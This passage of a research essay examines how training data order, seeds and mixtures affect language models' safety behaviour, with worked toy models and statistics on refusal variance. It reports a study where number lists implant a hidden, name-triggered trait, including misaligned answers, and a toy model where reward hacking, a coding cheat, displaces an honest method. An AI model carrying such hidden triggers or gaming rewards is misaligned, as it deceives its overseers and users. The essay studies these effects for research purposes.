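The other examples in the training data can change what an example teaches, even if its position stays the same. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that some sets of examples teach a trait only when mixed with clean data. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model can still pick up a trait from such lists if it starts from the same weights as the model that wrote them, an effect called subliminal learning. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When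 they mixed in 100,000 lists that Qwen had written without the German instruction for other users, the new copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the change. In a training set of fixed size, the rate of German peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists came from the German-speaking model, and it was zero when all or none of them did. The effect also extended to harmful traits in another experiment, where clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% under the system prompt that had accompanied the bad examples.

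Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model, and a stripped-down version is small enough to solve by hand. Let $a$ be the weight that ties the trait to the number task and $b$ the weight that ties it to the name Michael. Suppose the task registers three times as strongly as the name. The strength of the trait is then

$$3a+b\ \text{ on Michael's lists},\qquad 3a\ \text{ on other users' lists},\qquad b\ \text{ on an unrelated question from Michael}.$$

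Fitting Michael's lists requires $3a+b=1$, which many pairs of weights satisfy. Gradient descent from zero reaches the pair with the smallest sum of squares, $a=0.3$ and $b=0.1$. The task then contributes 0.9 of the trait's strength on these lists, and an unrelated question from Michael gets a strength of only 0.1. Fitting the clean lists as well requires $3a=0$, so the only solution is $a=0$ and $b=1$, and the trait appears at full strength whenever Michael asks something.

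The suspicious examples are the same in both training sets, so this effect comes from the other examples. Order can't cause it, because the regression solution depends only on which examples are in the set.

Order could still determine whether the composition effect appears. In the stripped-down model, suppose the run finishes Michael's lists before it starts the clean ones. The clean lists return $a$ to zero but leave $b$ at 0.1. In the opposite order, the clean lists change nothing, because both weights start at zero, and Michael's lists again leave $b$ at 0.1. $b$ reaches 1 only when the two kinds of list are mixed. A language model has far more ways to fit the data, so this is a prediction to test by training one on the same lists in separate blocks. If it held, interleaving would have a drawback, because the clean data would bring out a trait that Michael's lists would barely teach in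 a separate stage.

### When the model writes its own training data

In DPO on a fixed dataset, the next preference pair is the same whatever the model has learned so far. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses, so an early update changes the later data as well as the weights.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by an AI safety research group, works through a minimal case. The model chooses among a few actions, and action $i$ has a score $\theta_i$, a probability $\pi_i$ and a reward $r_i$. With $\bar r$ for the average reward, the policy and its gradient are

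$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}},\qquad \frac{\partial\bar r}{\partial\theta_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

An action's score rises when its reward is above the average $\bar r$, at a rate proportional to how often the model already chooses it. An action with zero probability therefore never gains, however high its reward. If two actions share the highest reward $r$, the gap between their scores grows at a rate of $(\pi_1-\pi_2)(r-\bar r)$, so whichever starts ahead keeps increasing its lead.

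Suppose a model answers a harmful request with a bare refusal 30% of the time, a refusal with an explanation 20% of the time, and compliance the other 50%. Both kinds of refusal earn a reward of 1, and compliance earns 0. Under these equations, bare refusals make up 83% of all refusals by the time compliance has fallen to 1%, up from 60% at the start, even though both kinds earn the same reward.

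Real training estimates the gradient from a limited number of sampled responses, so chance can give one action an initial lead. If an early batch happened to contain more bare refusals, the next update would make them more likely in the following batch, which would then reinforce them further. Geodesic ran simulations in which the two best actions began with equal probability, and different runs ended up favouring different ones. The runs differed less with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

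An early lead can settle the outcome between two equally rewarded behaviours, but it is less secure when the rewards differ. Geodesic also modelled a coding task with an honest approach that works 80% of the time and a cheat that always earns the reward. From equal starting probabilities, the model learned to cheat. When the cheat started out rare enough, the model learned the honest approach first. Near the start, when the average reward is close to zero, the honest approach gets the larger update if the cheat is less than 0.8 times as likely. Once the average reward passes 0.8, the honest approach earns less than average, so training makes it less likely. With enough further training, the cheat takes over.

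Geodesic stresses that toy models don't prove that the same thing happens in language models, but there are some signs that it might. The 2026 survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* reviews studies that found a first stage of reinforcement learning in which models mostly sample tokens they have already explored instead of the best ones. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that traits correlated with reward became more common during training in a small simulated policy. If a trait and a rewarded behaviour happen to appear together early on, both could spread.

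This feedback also makes the effect of order harder to study. A researcher can give two runs the same prompts in different orders, but after the first few updates the models write different responses. The comparison then measures the combined effect of prompt order and the resulting differences in the training data.

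## How much safety results vary between training runs

If the order of training examples affects safety, repeated training runs with the same recipe should produce models that refuse harmful requests at different rates. Two studies that fine-tuned chat models on harmless data found such differences, usually of a few percentage points and occasionally much more. Neither study isolated the effect of order, so their figures give only a rough upper limit on it.

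### Refusal after harmless fine-tuning

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, considered a company that fine-tunes a chat model on a customer's ordinary data. They trained LoRA adapters for eight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets, including general instructions, programming tasks and school mathematics. They ran all 40 combinations of model and dataset with three seeds, training for 200 steps with eight examples per step. They then gave each model 288 harmful requests and used another language model to judge whether each response complied. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the answers.

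The three seeds of a combination differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 percentage points, or about 14 requests. The largest difference was 26 points, or 75 requests. Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened if compliance rises by at least 10 points over the original model. In 4 of the 40 combinations, some seeds reached that threshold and others did not, so a researcher who ran only one seed could have reported either result.

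The larger differences between datasets held across training runs. Training on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, weakened refusal in all 21 runs on the seven main models. Training on school mathematics changed compliance by only a few points in every model except OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points depending on the seed.

The seed seems to affect whether fine-tuning suppresses refusal, but not whether the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes to each original model to separate the two kinds of request, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated them almost perfectly in every model. At the last token before the answer, the probes did less well in models whose refusal had weakened. In the four combinations with mixed results, the run that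 weakened refusal had lost more of this separation than the runs that preserved refusal.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied fewer models but used more seeds. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B for five epochs with five seeds, saving a checkpoint after every epoch. They used two sets of 14,624 general instructions, with the safety-related ones removed. The harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfils. In the most extreme case, Llama models trained for four epochs on Dolly, one of the two sets, scored from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests.

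Some of that range comes from the test itself, because the models sampled their answers at temperature 0.7, which lets them pick less likely tokens. With scores near 0.78 and one answer per request, sampling alone would typically spread five scores over at most about five points. Sampling probably doesn't explain all nine points, although this range was the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch. When Fraser and colleagues removed sampling by setting the temperature to zero, the scores still varied with the seed.

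Fine-tuning raised harmfulness in every case, whatever the random seed, but the seed can change the result of smaller comparisons. For example, Llama's average score was always higher at temperature 0.7 than at zero, yet the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model could have concluded the opposite.

### What one seed can change

In LoRA fine-tuning, the random seed sets the adapter's initial weights and the order of the examples. It can also control dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Cao and colleagues used seeds 0, 1 and 2, but in describing the training they don't say what each seed controlled. If the seed also determined which 1,600 examples a run drew from a larger dataset, the runs differed in their data as well as its order. Fraser and colleagues' runs avoid this problem because each epoch covers the whole dataset.

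Hardware adds variation that no seed controls. Computers round after each addition, so the total depends slightly on the order of the terms, and graphics processors don't always add in the same order. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested how far such differences can grow by repeating the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model with the same initial weights and data order. After identical safety training, the original and the repeats agreed with one another on which adversarial prompts to refuse barely more than models from different seeds did. A short fine-tuning run gives rounding differences much less time to grow than this pretraining, which used 100 billion tokens.

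To separate the effect of initial weights from that of example order, a researcher has to give each its own seed and run every combination of seeds. The made-up numbers below are rates of harmful compliance in percent.

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights 1 | 12 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| Initial weights 2 | 14 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Initial weights 3 | 10 | 16 | 13 | 13 |
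| Average | 12 | 18 | 15 | 15 |

The column averages differ by up to 6 points and the row averages by up to 4, so order matters somewhat more here. A researcher who used a single seed to set both the order and the initial weights would see only the diagonal (12, 20 and 13) and couldn't tell which of the two caused the differences. Real results would fit this pattern less neatly, because an order that suits one set of initial weights may not suit another, and hardware adds noise. Running some of the combinations twice would separate the hardware noise from the interaction between order and weights.

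Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) used this crossed design on BERT in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They independently varied the order of the data and the random initial weights of the new output layer, and found that the two contributed about equally to the variation in results. They tested BERT on classification tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, so the result is not direct evidence about refusals.

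The two sources of variation don't necessarily add together, however. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five small language models in each of three ways and reported the standard deviation of their final loss.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of the loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
| Data order only | 0.0072 |

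If data order and initial weights contributed independently and their effects added, varying both would have given a spread of about 0.0105. Varying the order alone produced 88% of the full spread, yet fixing the order removed only 7%. These estimates are rough because they come from five runs, but the paper cites earlier work in which any small disturbance was enough to cause most of the variation. If fine-tuning behaves the same way, a team that fixes its data order but not its initial weights will see nearly as much variation as before.

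Some of the variation between runs arises because scores fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next within each run. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which defines seed noise and data-order noise separately, averages each run's scores over its last few checkpoints before comparing runs. This makes sense for comparing training methods, but the unaveraged spread is the right measure for a developer who releases one checkpoint, because that checkpoint's score includes the fluctuation.

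### A safety study that varied only the order

Chang and colleagues' main experiment comes closest to measuring order noise in safety training. They started from 75 pretrained models, three for each of 25 pretraining datasets. They trained each model twice, using supervised fine-tuning that included safety data and then DPO, with a different seed each time that set only the order of the training examples. They then sampled 20 answers from each of the 150 finished models to each of about 3,200 adversarially worded harmful requests, enough to make sampling noise in a model's average negligible.

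The order of the post-training data accounted for 19% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, with a 95% interval of 11% to 37%. The pretraining dataset accounted for 49%, and differences between pretraining runs on the same dataset for 32%. In standard deviations, the effect of reordering the post-training examples was about 60% as large as that of changing the pretraining dataset. The 19% includes any hardware noise during post-training, and these percentages don't show how many points the refusal rate moved. All the models in this analysis were small, with one billion parameters.

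Reordering the training examples hardly changed which prompts the model failed to refuse. Between two models that differed only in order, the failure rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. A correlation ignores differences in the overall level, so the two results are compatible if a new order makes the model somewhat more or less likely to refuse in general. But all these prompts test refusal, a broad tendency learned from many training examples, so the experiment doesn't show how reordering affects a preference learned from only a handful of pairs.

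Souly and colleagues also isolated the effect of order by moving the same harmful examples to the start or the end of a run. Their comparison shows the effect of deliberately changing the examples' position, but not how much results vary between ordinary shuffles.

### When the order was not what researchers thought

Changing the random seed may not change the order of training examples, because the seed may not be passed to the code that shuffles them. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared DPO with other training methods on school mathematics and reported exactly the same DPO accuracy, 51.18%, for three different seeds.

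The cause was PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which divides the training data among processors. All the processors have to compute the same shuffle so that each can take a different share of it. The sampler therefore uses its own seed, which is 0 unless the program changes it, and Li's program never did. These runs updated all the weights of a pretrained model, so they had no random initial weights that could make them differ. Larger models with LoRA adapters also gave identical scores, which suggests that changing the run's seed didn't change the adapters' initial weights either.

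Li repaired the program and retrained 1.5-billion-parameter models with five methods. DPO now scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%, all below the original figure. SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, had scored 43.44% and now scored between 36.85% and 41.09%. Unless the repair changed something else, the faulty program had hidden the variation and also inflated both methods' scores, because the one order it always used happened to favor them. The ranking of the five methods stayed the same.

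*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that process images as well as text, reports scores from three training runs with different seeds. The seed changed the initial weights and dropout but not the shuffle in Hugging Face's training program, so all three runs saw the same batches in the same order. The scores didn't reveal this fault because they still differed by believable amounts, with standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.011. The paper discloses the fault and treats these standard deviations as a lower bound on the full variation.

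The opposite problem arises when researchers plan an order but the training program reshuffles the data. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five models on mixtures of helpful answers and refusals. They arranged the data files in four ways: helpful answers first, refusals first, the two interleaved, or everything in random order. They subtracted each model's refusal rate on harmless prompts from its rate on harmful ones. Random order gave the largest difference in 4 of 15 comparisons, about the one in four expected by chance. But the program reshuffled the data by default, so the order actually used in training is unknown. Zbib and colleagues acknowledge this and make no claim about order.

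Even without the reshuffling, counting wins would have tested only whether one arrangement is consistently better, not whether order changes the model. If order caused large but unpredictable changes, each arrangement would still win about a quarter of the time.

The sizes of the differences are more puzzling, because refusals of harmless prompts varied more across file arrangements than across seeds. Zbib and colleagues selected one configuration per model and repeated it with two more seeds. The refusal rate had a standard deviation of at most 0.57 points across seeds, which would typically spread four runs over about 1.2 points. For the same models and mixtures, the four file arrangements spread the rate over 3.4 to 5.5 points. The files may have kept some influence on the order, or they may have differed in more than order. The new seeds may also not have changed the shuffle. The researchers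 didn't keep the exact example counts or the results for each seed, which could have narrowed down the explanation.

Two of their DPO runs differed far more. One Llama model refused 29.5% of harmless prompts after training on a file that began with the harmless pairs, and another refused 74.8% after training on a file that began with the harmful pairs. There was only one run of each and no record of the order actually used in training, so the 45-point gap shows only that the set-up was fragile.

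### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher trains $n$ models with each of two methods and compares the averages. If one run's score has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between the averages has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, the researcher needs that gap to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 times as large as this standard deviation. Solving for $n$ gives the budget that Sweeney proposes for each method:

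$$n\;\geq\;2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2\approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Sweeney uses $\sigma$ for order noise alone, which AdamW makes larger in short runs. But in an ordinary comparison, $\sigma$ has to include variation from everything that differs between runs. The table applies the formula to refusal rates. It also shows how often comparing one run per method would favour the worse method, assuming normally distributed scores.

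| Standard deviation, points | True gap, points | Runs per method | Wrong choice with one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 12% |
| 5 | 10 | 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 24% |
| 5 | 2 | 99 | 39% |

The first row is close to the typical case reported by Cao and colleagues, a range of 5 points over three runs, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3. When the calculated budget is as small as 4 or 6 runs, one or two extra runs are advisable because the researcher also has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same few scores.

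Sweeney's comparison of two mathematics-and-code mixes, with 25 shuffles of each, shows how the budget changes with the learning rate. Every run took 512 steps. The first four columns come from the experiment, and the last is calculated from them using the formula.

| Learning rate | Average gap in test loss | Standard deviation | Wrong sign with one shuffle each | Runs needed per mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
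| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% | 8 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% | 65 |
| $2\times10^{-4}$ | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% | 174 |

"Wrong" here means disagreeing with the average over all 25 shuffles. At the highest learning rate that average is uncertain, because its standard error is about 0.0012, nearly as large as the gap. Such small gaps in test loss make errors likely, but a safety method that cuts harmful compliance by 20 points would seldom look worse in such a comparison. The risk of error is greatest for papers that report an improvement of two or three points from one run of each method.

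Researchers rarely know $\sigma$. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) retrained one Greek reasoning model with three seeds. Each seed set both the adapter's initial weights and the order of the training examples. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Every effect of data or training recipe that they had measured from single runs was smaller than this range, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

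The three runs' scores had an estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Detecting a 5-point difference between methods would take 13 runs per method if the true standard deviation were 4.4, 4 runs if it were 2.3, and 482 if it were 27.7. Ten pilot runs would narrow the interval to between about 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. Two of the scores are close together and the third is far below them, which looks more like an occasional failure than even scatter. In such cases, listing all the scores is more informative than giving an average and a standard deviation.

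Too few runs can also hide real differences between methods. Li tested 19 alternatives to plain DPO with five seeds each, found none significantly better, and states that the design could detect differences of one point. But plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If the alternatives varied as much, five runs per method could reliably detect only gaps of about four points, and correcting for 19 comparisons would raise that threshold. Detecting a one-point gap would take 81 runs per method. The best alternative averaged 4.1 points above plain DPO, so the experiment doesn't rule out that changing the loss function helps.

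### Why testing the released model is not enough

Developers test the specific model they release, so for the behaviours those tests cover, variation between training runs makes no difference to users. If the released model refuses the requests it should refuse, users are not affected by the fact that training on the same examples in a different order would have produced a worse model.

Tests cover only a small share of what people ask. A general benchmark is likely to miss narrow safety rules that only a few preference pairs teach, and these rules are also the most exposed to the effects of training order. Test results also apply only to the weights that were tested. If the developer corrects a few examples and trains again, the examples will be in a different order and the new model will need its own tests. Chang and colleagues compared models that differed only in the order of their post-training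 data. The adversarial prompt format that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs. In the remaining third, a developer who concentrated on the old model's worst weakness would have missed the new model's.

A claim that a method makes models safer needs evidence from more than one training run, because other people will use the method with different shuffles of the data. The best of several runs is a worse guide than one chosen at random, because its score overstates what the method usually achieves. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of five runs will on average score about 6 points above the method's true mean. The developer may still have good reason to release that model.

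Individual answers can also change between runs while the average stays the same. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* reports results from fine-tuning the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds. Accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. Two models with the same refusal rate on a safety test could likewise comply with different requests, and this difference would be visible only in the results for each prompt.

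### What a run should record

To let other researchers check whether order affected a result, a team would need to record:

- the version of the dataset and the row number of every example, in the sequence in which the optimizer used them;
- separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order, dropout and the sampled answers;
- the batch size, the number of processors and how many small batches the program combined into each update;
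- the optimizer and learning-rate schedule, and whether the optimizer state carried over from an earlier stage;
- the hardware, the library versions and whether deterministic mode was on;
- which checkpoint the team tested and how they chose it;
- the score of every run, including any they set aside, with the answer to each prompt, the temperature and the judge.

The row numbers matter most for reconstructing the order of training examples, because a seed alone is not enough. At four bytes each, the row numbers for a DPO stage like Olmo's take up about one megabyte.

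A team can catch most faults of this kind before training starts by printing the row numbers of the first few batches for two different seeds, then repeating one of the seeds. The two seeds should give different rows, and the repeated seed should give the same rows again. If the team intends to reshuffle between epochs, the order should also change each epoch, since DistributedSampler repeats its order unless the program updates its epoch number. These checks take minutes. They would have exposed both sampler faults and shown Zbib and colleagues whether training followed the order in their files.
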